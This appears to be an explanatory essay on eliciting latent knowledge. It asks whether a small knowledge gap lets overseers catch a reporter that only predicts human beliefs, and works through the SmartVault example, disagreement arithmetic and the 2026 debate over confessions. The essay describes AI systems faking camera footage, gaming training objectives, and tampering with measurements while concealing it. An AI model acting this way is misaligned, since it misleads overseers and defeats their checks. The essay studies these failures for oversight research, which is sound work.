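# Can a small knowledge gap between AI and overseers expose a reporter that only predicts human beliefs?

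## Two ways an AI system can answer questions about what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot observe. The knowledge is "latent" because the system uses it to do its job without stating it. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu at the Alignment Research Center.

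*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI that reads a weather report and answers questions about the weather. Some questions concern things the report covers, like rainfall and temperature. Others concern things the AI can only infer, such as whether the sun was shining. Its developers want its best guess on both, but they did not observe whether the sun was shining either, so they cannot check that answer when they grade it.

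An AI that runs a factory may understand that a plan will go badly in some way its overseers cannot observe. An overseer is the person or group who labels and checks the AI's answers, with whatever tools they have. If the overseers could ask the AI about the plan and get an honest answer, they could stop the plan without having to follow it in detail. But an AI can learn to give the answer its overseers would have given themselves, and on most everyday questions nobody could tell that answer from an honest one.

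### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues build their report around an imaginary security system. A diamond sits on a pedestal in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate well, so an AI operates it.

The AI chooses its actions using two learned models. The first takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. The second learns to imitate people's judgments of whether the diamond looks safe in such predictions. The AI then searches many candidate sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

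Every judgment in this loop is based on footage, so a plan that keeps the diamond safe gets the same score as one that loses it but leaves the picture intact. In the crudest example, from *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the report, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens, and the people watching see a diamond and approve. This can happen even if the search has no bias towards theft, because it picks whichever future looks best on camera. Christiano had already pointed out in *My research methodology* that a faked future can look much better than any real one available.

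The obvious fix is to add more cameras, perhaps watching one another, or to send in a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues favour extra sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough system might get around them all. They also dislike the prospect of having to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

They are hopeful because the model's forecasts are accurate. If the model correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because somebody will tape a photo over the lens, the computation behind that forecast must include the photo somewhere. The system already has the information, so the overseers could try asking for it. An answer of "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the trick worked.

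### The truthful reporter and the human-simulating reporter

The predictor is the part of the AI that models the world and forecasts observations. The reporter is the part that answers questions. Developers attach the reporter to the predictor, give it access to the predictor's internal state, and train it on questions with known answers.

To explain how a reporter might work, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human overseer both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by arrows that show which depend on which. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. Given the values of the observed variables, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are far messier, but they think a method that fails in this simple case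 is unlikely to do better in a real network.

The two nets may contain different variables. The predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while the person thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". A truthful reporter translates the predictor's conclusions into the person's terms. Here, it searches the points for the diamond and gives the description that fits the diamond's location. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

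A human-simulating reporter, or "human simulator", takes much less from the predictor. It uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and ignores anything the predictor has inferred about events off camera. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this distinction to explain the problem, as background to a training method for language models.

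In an easy case, a thief tries the outer door, the vault locks it, and the thief gives up. The camera shows the diamond on the pedestal throughout. Someone then asks whether the diamond is still there. The truthful reporter answers yes because the predictor represents the diamond as being there. The human-simulating reporter also answers yes because a person watching would believe it is there.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of solutions submitted for its prizes, introduces a more skilled robber. This robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and leaves with the diamond. The screen goes up between two frames, too fast for the camera to catch. The predictor's internal state includes the screen and the theft, so when asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the truthful reporter answers no. The human-simulating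 reporter answers yes, because a person would see an undisturbed diamond and couldn't interpret the vault's intricate actions. The two reporters differ only when the person's conclusion differs from the predictor's. If the screen had taken a full second to go up, the camera would have caught it and both reporters would have answered no.

A reporter is "truthful" in this sense if it states what the predictor believes, even when the predictor is wrong. Christiano and colleagues allow for tricks that fool both the AI and the people watching, in which case the truthful reporter would say the diamond is safe when it isn't. The person could also be right where the predictor is wrong, and then the human-simulating reporter would give the better answer.

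Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", so they stick to cases that are hard to dispute. In these cases, the question is about something concrete that people understand, and some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the predictor's forecasts. A predictor that forecasts an unbroken picture of the diamond because it has modelled the screen easily meets these conditions.

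A human-simulating reporter need not be trying to deceive anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* addresses this misunderstanding. According to the post, the reporter has learned to reason for itself from the footage, much as a person would, because that can be simpler than learning to read a huge predictor that works in unfamiliar concepts. Such a reporter never looks up the predictor's conclusion, so it has nothing to conceal. The post calls "human simulator" a bad name because it suggests that the reporter wants to simulate a human. It adds that a reporter could also reason for itself in ways that differ from a human's, and would still be little use on questions well beyond human reach.

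Christiano's earlier description, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, sounds more sinister. The worry there is a system that games its training objective, though Christiano adds that gaining influence need not be the system's motive. The motive makes no difference to the diamond's owner, who is told the diamond is there when it is gone. But it could matter to anyone trying to catch such a reporter, since a search for signs of bad intent might find nothing.

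### Why training on easy questions cannot separate them

Most people would first try training the reporter on questions they can answer themselves, which Christiano and colleagues treat as the baseline strategy. People would often mislabel hard situations, so they label examples in which a weak AI runs the vault and any attempt at tampering is obvious. They train the reporter on these examples and hope it will keep answering truthfully once a stronger AI takes over.

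The hope is reasonable because the predictor must already understand the situation to make its forecasts, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural thing for a reporter to learn. Christiano, who had earlier called this the naive training strategy, reported that a large share of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he had talked to expected some strategy to make capable models generalize in this honest way.

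The difficulty lies in what training can measure. Training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, a number that grows as the reporter's answers depart from the labels. Write T(q) for the truthful reporter's answer to a question q, H(q) for the human-simulating reporter's answer, and y(q) for the label a person gave. If the predictor and the person both have the facts right on every question in the training set, then for every such question

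T(q) = H(q) = y(q)

and the two reporters have the same loss. A million more questions of the same kind would not change that. The question about the robber's screen would separate them, but people watching the footage would get that one wrong, so it is not among the questions they can label with justified confidence. Which reporter comes out of training then depends on something other than the answers, such as which of the two is simpler for the network to compute. Christiano and colleagues do not think it obvious which one would win.

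All of that assumes perfect labels. If some labels are wrong, training favours the human-simulating reporter over the truthful one. Suppose people label 10,000 questions, and in 20 of them a trick fools them into writing "yes" when the answer is "no". If the truthful reporter's predictor detected all 20 tricks, its answers differ from those 20 labels, and training penalises it for 20 correct answers. The human-simulating reporter, if it simulates well, repeats the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues remark that simulating the human is in a sense the correct way to produce the labels, since the labels came from a human.

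Yudkowsky (2016) made this point before their report did, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. He imagines one person placing objects in front of an AI's webcam while another presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry on the pedestal. The AI is supposed to learn what a strawberry is, but the data record button presses, and the second person also presses the button for a convincing plastic strawberry. A model of what makes the second person press the button will therefore fit the data better than the concept of a strawberry does.

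Only a predictable mistake has this effect. If a labeller's finger slips and nothing in the situation foreshadows it, the mistake counts equally against both reporters. *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* therefore refers to "predictable errors", and the appendix on data in the 2021 report refers to systematic ones. But a capable enough system may be able to predict many labelling mistakes. In Yudkowsky's story, the labeller slips on a banana peel and marks a scarf as a strawberry, and from then on the best-fitting model takes account of whether there is a banana peel on the control-room floor. How many predictable mistakes a developer can tolerate depends on how strongly training favours the truthful reporter to begin with. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because the tie between the two reporters is already a problem without them.

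### Worst-case analysis

The baseline strategy might still work. When both reporters have equal loss, training could find the truthful one, and perhaps it usually would. Christiano and colleagues still reject the strategy because they use worst-case analysis, dropping a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely. They do this because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work until the systems pass human level in areas that matter and then fail very quickly, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, compares one form of this attitude to that of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that usually nobody is listening, but a scheme that is secure under that assumption will also work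 in easier conditions. Worst-case analysis does not show how soon the baseline would fail in practice, and so whether people could first get enough help from weaker systems that they can still oversee.

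## The argument from small gaps, premise by premise

Some people expect weaker systems to give enough help. They can accept that a reporter that only predicts human beliefs would be dangerous in a system that knows far more than its overseers. But if the first really useful systems know only slightly more than people do, such a reporter will nearly always give the same answers as a truthful one, and people can check the exceptions. By the time the knowledge gap is large, those systems may have helped to find a better method.

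No single text seems to contain this whole argument. Its parts come from the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, from a post that Christiano published earlier that year, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, and from the discussion underneath the post. The numbered version here is a reconstruction:

1. The first AI systems that can help much with alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, know little that their overseers do not.
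2. A truthful reporter and a human-simulating reporter for such a system therefore rarely give different answers.
3. Where the answers differ, people who look carefully enough can work out which one is right.
4. These checks expose a human-simulating reporter, or training on their results replaces it with a truthful one.
5. The errors that escape the checks do too little damage to matter before a better method arrives.

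### Where the premises come from

The premise about early systems develops a view that Christiano and colleagues attribute to optimists. In their experience, people who expect alignment to work out in practice believe one of two things, often without saying so. Some think ELK will be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, perhaps because the baseline strategy of training on easy questions will work. Others think ELK will be a problem for superintelligent systems, but that developers can manage by training only weaker ones, using techniques that break a task into pieces people can understand. These techniques include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate another AI's work. The weaker systems could then help bring about a more stable situation, for example by solving alignment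 themselves.

That belief is about how strong the systems are, but the small-gap argument requires one about what they know. A weak system with access to a sensor that nobody else can read may know a lot that its overseers don't. A very strong system may find a proof that no mathematician could have found, but once a computer has checked the proof, the overseers also know that the theorem is true. The argument depends on the knowledge gap, which is the share of relevant questions that the model gets right and its overseers get wrong.

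In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano predicted that models telling people what they want to hear would eventually become a severe problem, but he did not expect it in systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Much stronger systems now exist, so his prediction supports the premise only for earlier, weaker ones.

The claim that the two reporters would rarely differ follows almost directly from how Christiano and colleagues define them. Exactly how often they differ depends on which questions people ask and how much the model's mistakes overlap with people's.

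For the premise about checking, the most useful source is a division of questions in Christiano's post:

- questions that people can answer quickly
- questions that people can answer with careful thought
- questions on which careful people make mistakes, but a really thorough analysis can catch them
- questions on which people never get the right answer

Christiano imagines developers who have trained a model to answer the first three kinds of question accurately and wonder how it will answer the last kind. A reporter that predicts people's first impressions would already be wrong on questions that take careful thought or thorough analysis, and people can discover those errors. The small-gap argument works best if nearly all the disagreements are of this sort, with almost no questions that people never get right.

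In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, alignment researcher Jan Leike gives a general reason to expect checking to be feasible. Evaluating work should be easier than producing it, an AI assistant can make the evaluation easier still, and the assistant's own job is in turn easier to evaluate. This reasoning applies better to a proof or software than to the SmartVault, where the judge may have only footage that the plan has tampered with.

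Christiano and colleagues also discuss the idea that checks could train away a human-simulating reporter. They point out that if overseers had another way to know what happened in cases that would fool a person watching, they could reward the reporter for the true answer, which would favour the truthful reporter. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the other people watching, and then label the result. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is not enough in the worst case, because training might produce a reporter that predicts what a better-informed human would conclude.

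The last premise, about the damage done in the meantime, has the weakest support. It rests on the optimists' hope for help from weaker systems and on a remark by Christiano, in the discussion of the post, that people might get a lot of useful work out of AI before this kind of oversight breaks down. Neither includes an estimate of how much damage a human-simulating reporter would do in that time.

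### Three conclusions that need different support

A small gap makes disagreements rare and easier to check. Because it helps in both ways, people can easily draw one conclusion and then assume another that needs more support.

A weaker conclusion is that a human-simulating reporter would do little harm while the gap is small. For this to hold, the reporters must rarely differ (premise 2) and the undetected differences must be minor (premise 5). Nobody has to catch or repair the reporter, although checks would reduce the number of errors that get through. Both premises are needed because even if the reporters disagree on only one question in a thousand, the owner has still lost the diamond if that question is whether it is still in the vault. The vault's search for plans that look good on camera can also turn up the rare plan on which the reporters disagree, so a low rate of disagreement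 on ordinary questions may be weak evidence about the plans it finds.

A different conclusion is that overseers can detect the human-simulating reporter. This requires checks that work (premise 3) and that reveal which kind of reporter they have (the first half of premise 4), but it does not require disagreements to be rare. Rarity makes detection harder, because overseers cannot tell the human-simulating reporter from the truthful one if both give the same answer to every question the overseers ask.

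When a careful check shows that the reporter was wrong, overseers also have to rule out the possibility that the predictor made the mistake and a truthful reporter repeated it. Better evidence would be a case in which the reporter said that the diamond was there, but the predictor made a correct forecast that made sense only if the diamond was gone. Several such cases, all matching the mistakes that people make at first sight, would be hard to explain unless the reporter was predicting human beliefs. Overseers who found them could stop relying on the reporter even if they did not know how to train a better one.

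The most ambitious conclusion is that training will select the truthful reporter. This requires adding the results of the checks to the training data, so that a reporter that repeats people's first impressions has a higher loss on the corrected questions (premises 3 and 4). But an upgraded simulator, which predicts what overseers would conclude after their most careful check, also answers those questions correctly, so the corrections don't penalise it. Even if training removes the simple simulator, the argument needs a further premise that training favours the truthful reporter among those that pass every check.

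This extra premise may not matter much at first for the conclusion about harm. As long as careful checks lead people to the truth, an upgraded simulator gives true answers and does its users no harm. It becomes a problem when they keep it and attach it to a system whose knowledge goes beyond what their checks can establish.

### Optimism about oversight and optimism about generalization

Christiano's post proposed experiments to test whether a model trained to be honest about things people can check would also be honest about things they can't. A commenter replied that people could be hopeful for two reasons. One is "optimism about generalization", the view that a model that has learned from easier decisions will keep behaving well on some very important ones that people can't train it on directly.

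The other is "optimism about scalable oversight", which the commenter found much more plausible. On this view, there are few or no decisions that people can never get right, and nobody needs to hand any such decision directly to an AI. People can use AI on questions they can supervise, and the results will help them with the rest. A model could summarise the best arguments on both sides of a difficult question, produce scientific insights that people can evaluate for themselves, or guide them through a long series of smaller questions.

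If the commenter is right, Christiano's category of questions that people never get right is nearly empty, at least among questions that matter. But the commenter offered no count of such decisions, and a decision that people understand well can still depend on a fact that nobody can see. For example, anyone who knew that a plan ended with the diamond stolen could decide whether to approve it, but finding that out is difficult.

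Christiano agreed with the commenter's description of the two views and usually thought in terms of oversight too, but saw cases in which oversight would be inadequate. Christiano described a "quantitative/empirical game" of getting useful work out of AI before the approach failed, but wanted to know whether there was a chance of going straight to a method that would scale indefinitely. Such a method would have to meet a very high standard, something like giving answers that reflect everything the system knows. Someone playing the quantitative game can accept a reporter that is occasionally wrong and ask how often it is wrong and how much harm the errors do.

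They also disagreed about what checking does to a model. Christiano suggested rewarding answers that seem plausible and agree with one another, even when nobody can tell whether they are true. There are many bad ways to answer questions, and each stricter check eliminates some of them. Eventually the only ways left are those that would pass any number of checks, and the result depends on whether telling the truth is the easiest of these to learn. Christiano thought this condition would be much easier to meet than getting the truth from the start, because staying coherent under questioning takes a lot of work and requires really understanding what people mean by their words.

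The commenter doubted that so few possibilities would remain. A completely honest policy would pass the checks, but so would a coherent policy that is often inaccurate, and coherent policies with any level of inaccuracy in between. Training for plausibility would probably reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to spot. This is a serious worry for the premise that checks train away a human-simulating reporter, because overseers could be reassured by a falling error rate while missing the errors that remain.

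The two agreed that a negative result in the proposed experiments would count against optimism about generalization but not against optimism about oversight. The commenter put the chance of a negative result at over 80%. Christiano was less pessimistic. He thought honest reporting was more likely to generalize than good decision-making, because translating a model's beliefs into words is the same task everywhere, while good decisions have no such uniform pattern. In practice, he expected to use both approaches, relying on generalization where it seems to work and using the facts it yields to help with oversight.

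Oversight alone can support the conclusion that a human-simulating reporter does little harm. Getting a reporter that stays truthful after the knowledge gap grows also requires generalization.

### Why a temporary method might be enough

Bootstrapping means using AI systems that people can still oversee to help work out how to oversee stronger ones. Someone might therefore settle for a method they expect to fail eventually, since a reporter only has to stay reliable until its successor is ready. Some researchers who doubt that helpful behaviour would generalize without limit are more hopeful about a series of "short hops", each from one generation of models to a slightly more capable one.

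However, part of the reporter's work under this plan is to judge new ideas about alignment, a subject on which human experts disagree and are sometimes badly wrong. If overseers ask a human-simulating reporter whether a proposed training method is safe, it will give the answer they would have reached anyway and miss any flaw they overlooked. The system could still be a great help by writing code, running experiments or finding proofs, since people can check much of that work without trusting the system's opinion. How far bootstrapping gets may depend on how much of alignment research can be checked this way.

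Christiano and colleagues describe both of the optimists' beliefs as hopes. They don't claim that bootstrapping will fail, but they want a worst-case solution so that nobody has to rely on those hopes. They think such a solution would matter most if AI progress is fast or humanity's response is uncoordinated. Both conditions weaken the small-gap argument. Fast progress shortens the time in which the gap is small, and when coordination is poor, a developer who ignores the limits of a temporary method can do harm even if everyone else respects them.

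They also suspect that a worst-case method might be easier to design than a merely practical one, because researchers can test ideas on simple imaginary cases and quickly discard the failures, without waiting for experiments on real systems. But worst-case ELK may not be solvable. Christiano puts the odds that it is at perhaps 50%, according to the 2021 report. Anyone who accepts that figure needs a plan in case it isn't, and getting help from weaker systems is an obvious candidate.

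The theoretical work is useful for that plan too. According to Christiano and colleagues, if we knew where ELK fails, we would know how far to trust debate and recursive reward modelling. They also think that if finding a better approach to alignment will be one of the most important jobs for AI systems, people should do more of that work in advance, because the systems may have uneven abilities and need close supervision.

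Nobody they had spoken to thought both that ELK could be a real problem in practice and that it was safe to leave unsolved. In their example, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania that may be making drones to kill everyone, and the people in charge understand too little to tell. The optimists and the worst-case researchers agree that this would be intolerable, but they disagree about whether the world will get a better method before it reaches that point.

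### The dispute over confessions in 2026

The same disagreement came up again in January 2026, when Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued for a training method developed at OpenAI in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. After doing a task, the model writes a second output, a "confession", about how it behaved. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they explain that the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and that a model that admits to misbehaving keeps any reward the misbehaviour earned. They compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. They hypothesize that this will teach models to be as honest as possible in confessions.

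One argument for confessions is that verifying a single admitted fault is easier than searching a whole piece of work for faults. A critic replied that this was probably true of current models but would not stay true for long. The critic's example was a model that tampers with a measurement in a way people would be unlikely to notice, then reports what a person looking at the obvious signals would have said. Checking that report is as hard as checking the original work. Even so, the critic expected confessions to be powerful for aligning early versions of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), especially against flagrant cheating, and to help much less with superintelligence. The critic therefore comes close to accepting the small-gap argument while the gap is small.

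The critic also described how checks could train a model to keep quiet about tampering. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the judge notices some subtle tampering, and a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands an honest account of it and marks the confession as inaccurate. If the penalties for both outcomes are about the same, the model does better by confessing to a few trivial faults and leaving out the tampering. The critic suggested a large bonus for admitting to something serious, which might work whenever the judge had more than about a 20% chance of understanding the admission.

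A defender of confessions replied that a model is safer confessing if it cannot perfectly predict what it will get away with. The defender added that the developers were exploring judges with more computing time than the model they judge, and heavy penalties for leaving out any tampering. These measures strengthen the premise that checks expose a bad reporter, but only if the judge can at least sometimes recognise what the model left out.

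Another participant argued directly for bootstrapping, saying that methods that work only on roughly human-level systems are worth having because those systems might then do more of the alignment work. The reply was that if human-level intelligence could make great progress on the problem, human researchers would have made more already. Human-level systems could be more numerous and work faster than human researchers, which might speed up experiments and other work that people know how to check. This would help less with questions where researchers cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

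## How often truthful and human-simulating answers differ

According to the small-gap argument, the two reporters will rarely disagree if the knowledge gap is small. For yes-or-no questions, simple counting shows when that conclusion follows. None of the argument's sources seems to do this counting, so the formula below and the examples based on it are also a reconstruction.

### Counting the disagreements

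Suppose the overseers and the model answer the same large set of yes-or-no questions. Let h be the share that the overseers get wrong, m the share that the model gets wrong, and b the share that both get wrong. The truthful reporter gives the model's answers. The human-simulating reporter, if it simulates perfectly, gives the overseers' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the two can differ only if one is right and the other is wrong. Only the model is right on a share h − b of the questions, and only the overseers are right on a share m − b. The disagreement rate is the sum of these:

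d = (h − b) + (m − b) = h + m − 2b

The first term, h − b, is the knowledge gap.

If the overseers and the model are each wrong on 10% of the questions, the disagreement rate depends entirely on how many of their errors coincide:

| Both wrong (b) | Only the model right (h − b) | Only the overseers right (m − b) | Disagreement rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
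| 1% | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

In the 1% row, the errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong when the overseers are wrong than when they are right. Both are wrong on 10% of 10% of the questions, or 1%, and the reporters disagree on 18%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about pairs of language models. Two models that are each right half the time may fail on completely different questions, and two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance.

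d can be close to zero in two ways. One is for both sides to be right nearly all the time, since d cannot exceed h + m. If each is wrong on one question in 200, they disagree on at most 1% of the questions, whichever questions they get wrong. This is the most favourable case for the small-gap argument, and it may hold for work that people can check thoroughly.

The other way for d to be small is for the model and the overseers to make mistakes on the same questions, but their mistakes must overlap heavily. If each is wrong on 10% of questions, d falls to 1% only when b is 9.5%. The model would then have to be wrong on 95% of the questions the overseers get wrong, compared with 10% by chance.

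Comparing average accuracy cannot show whether this is so, because subtracting one error rate from the other cancels b. Suppose the overseers are wrong on 10% of the questions and the model on 5%. The difference is five percentage points, but d could be anything from 5% to 15%, and it is 14% if the errors are independent. The disagreement rate equals the difference in accuracy only when one side knows everything the other knows. The small-gap argument works only if the overseers know almost everything the model knows. AI abilities are uneven across fields, so one overall figure could also hide a field in which the model is far ahead.

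When a question has more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong and still disagree, so the formula gives a lower bound on d.

### When only one side is right

Overseers want a truthful reporter for cases where only the model is right, such as the robber's screen. But when only the overseers are right, the human-simulating reporter gives the better answer.

The argument's first premise limits only the first kind of case, so it does not guarantee that disagreements are rare. Suppose a weak model gets 30% of the questions wrong and its overseers get 5% wrong, including 4.9% that both get wrong. The knowledge gap is then only 0.1%, but the reporters disagree on 25.2% of the questions, because the model also gets 25.1% wrong that the overseers get right.

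This barely weakens the conclusion about harm, because the human-simulating reporter gives the right answer in almost all of those disagreements. The relevant number for harm is h − b, and d can be large without anyone being misled. But overseers who graded the truthful reporter against their own answers would mark it wrong on a quarter of the questions, and nearly all of the answers they marked wrong would in fact be wrong.

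Even perfect checks might not help the truthful reporter. If the overseers replaced all their labels with the true answers, the truthful reporter would be wrong on a share m of the questions and the human-simulating reporter on a share h. Training on these labels therefore favours the truthful reporter only if the model makes fewer mistakes than the overseers made at first sight. If m and h are equal, the two reporters score the same, and each is right in half of their disagreements, however much their errors overlap.

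This is a problem for the small-gap argument. When the overseers know everything the model knows, they miss little by relying on a human-simulating reporter, but training on true labels doesn't favor the truthful reporter and may penalize it. Training only on easy questions avoids the problem if the predictor is right about all of them, but overseers then need a way to identify those questions.

Christiano and colleagues face a version of this problem in their proposal to use labels from a trusted human operator. Some of the operator's tricks may also fool the AI, and the operator's correct labels will then penalise the truthful reporter. They hope the truthful reporter will at least avoid unnecessary penalties.

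### How far human and model errors overlap

Nobody seems to have measured these shares for a reporter attached to a predictor. The closest evidence comes from research on complementarity, which asks how well people and AI systems can make up for each other's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures overlap by "excess joint error", the covariance between human and AI errors. In our notation this is b − hm, the share of questions that both get wrong minus the share expected by chance. Each percentage point of excess lowers the disagreement rate by two points.

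Several studies suggest that the excess is usually positive. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that, on everyday reasoning problems, people and language models did well and badly on similar items. Changing a single word could make a problem easier or harder for both. The mistakes were also very consistent across language models.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studied forecasting, where error is measured by how far off an answer is, not just whether it is wrong. Human and model errors were again positively correlated. The experimenters then tried to remove this correlation with prompts that told the model, for instance, to predict and correct human errors, reason against the human view or rely on different information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

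Such overlap is expected if some questions are simply hard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a classic software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites evidence from breast-cancer screening that lesions difficult for radiologists are difficult for AI.

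But errors have to overlap far more than chance predicts for disagreements to be rare. Amoei and colleagues argue that hospitals should record how clinicians' errors overlap with a model's before adopting it, and they illustrate this with invented figures for 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8% of cases, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%, which is about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Yet if each case were a yes-or-no question, the two would disagree on 14% of cases, compared with 15.6% for independent errors. The difference is small because errors are fairly rare, so even the doubled overlap covers few cases.

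Amoei and colleagues invented the figures because they know of no published breakdown of this kind for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) measured one for a different task, comparing a pair of fine-tuned language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The models and the experts were both right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20.

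The models and the experts therefore disagreed on at least 45 of the 89 pitches, or 51%. Both were wrong on 20 pitches, and their error rates predict about 19 if their errors were independent. The sample is small and the task is unusually hard, as the experts were right on only 42% of the pitches. Still, these experts' errors gave almost no clue to the models' errors, and the small-gap argument needs a much stronger relationship between the two.

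Error consistency puts such results on a common scale. Researchers developed it to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people, and Goel and colleagues build on it. For yes-or-no questions, it equals one minus the ratio of d to the disagreement rate expected from independent errors, so it is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two sides never disagree. It is about 0.1 for the invented hospital and about 0.03 for the pitches. The earlier example, in which both sides are wrong on 10% of questions but disagree on only 1%, corresponds to a score of 0.94.

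Other measurements bear more directly on the first premise because they show which side is right when people and AI disagree. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorted test questions by whether people alone and AI alone had answered them correctly. On most of the datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and advanced science, the AI alone was right much more often than the people alone. On a dataset called Hidden Agenda, people and AI rarely got the same questions wrong, so b is close to zero and d is close to its maximum of h + m.

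Those results count against the first premise if the overseers are people working without help. The premise is more plausible for expert overseers with plenty of time and good tools, who would get more of the questions right and so reduce the gap. A developer would therefore have to measure how often truthful and human-simulating answers agree, using the actual overseers and the sort of questions they will ask, before relying on the small-gap argument.

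Who answers first also matters. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a clinical trial in which a model answered either before the clinician or after seeing the clinician's answer. It listed all the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it went first and in 48% when it went second. Models can influence people too. In another trial they cite, physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Overseers who copy a model's mistakes will disagree with it less, but only because b has gone up.

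### When the overseers are AI systems

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other language models, and there is better evidence about how models' errors overlap with each other. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more strongly correlated errors among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from one another's in a comparison on 2,133 medical cases, cited by Amoei and colleagues.

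A developer who replaced human overseers with AI ones might therefore see the disagreement rate fall. Part of the fall could come from errors that the overseer and the model share, and comparing the two reporters cannot reveal those errors. The fall could therefore seem to support the second premise more than it does.

Similar models also tend to grade each other generously. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a more accurate Llama model. This suggests that a low disagreement rate is less reassuring when the overseer is an AI system built much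 like the model it oversees, though it doesn't show how far a model's errors overlap with those of people.

### Plans chosen because they look good

So far, d has been an average over a fixed set of questions, but the SmartVault searches for plans that look good on camera.

An example in an appendix to the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues shows how much selection can matter. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Christiano and colleagues use the example for a different purpose, to look for suspicious patterns in a human-simulating reporter's answers, and they acknowledge that 1% is unrealistically high for random actions.

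Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans. About 100 protect the diamond, about 100 lose it but fake the footage, and the remaining 9,800 lose it in plain view. If the predictor detects the fakes, the truthful and human-simulating reporters disagree only about those 100 plans, or 1% of the total. Now the search discards every plan that looks bad. Half of the 200 remaining plans are fakes, so the disagreement rate is 50%. The knowledge gap between the overseers and the model is the same as before, but the overseers' error rate has risen from 1% to 50% because the search has changed which plans they see.

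More realistic numbers need not help. If p is the share of plans that really protect the diamond and f is the share that fake the footage, the disagreement rate among plans that look safe is

f / (f + p)

which depends only on how common fakes are compared with real successes. If each makes up one plan in a million, the reporters disagree about one random plan in a million but still about half of the plans that look safe. To bring that half down to 1%, real protection would have to be 99 times as common as fakery.

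Christiano and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which some plans share a feature that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. The predictor assigns these plans a 49% chance of tampering and a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. A person who notices the feature but doesn't understand its significance still puts the chance of tampering at 1%. If the search settles on plans of this type, roughly 49 out of every 50 that look safe will do so only because of tampering.

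Even these figures assume that the search is equally likely to pick any of the plans that look safe. If faked footage looks even slightly better than real footage, a search for the best-looking footage will pick a fake almost every time.

A system with a small knowledge gap knows few tricks that its overseers don't, but its search needs only one that works, and it can use that trick repeatedly. A gap that is tiny when averaged over all the questions people might ask could still contain such a trick. A weak search might never find a plan that fakes the footage, in which case f is effectively zero and the small-gap argument still holds. This is a reasonable hope for the earliest systems.

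Overseers can avoid being misled by the average disagreement rate if they measure disagreement on the plans the search proposes, though they would still need to work out how many checks this takes. The high disagreement rate among those plans also makes a truthful reporter very valuable. In the example with 10,000 plans, a truthful reporter would reject the 100 fakes and keep the 100 plans that work, while the human-simulating reporter would accept all 200.

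### Training on approval

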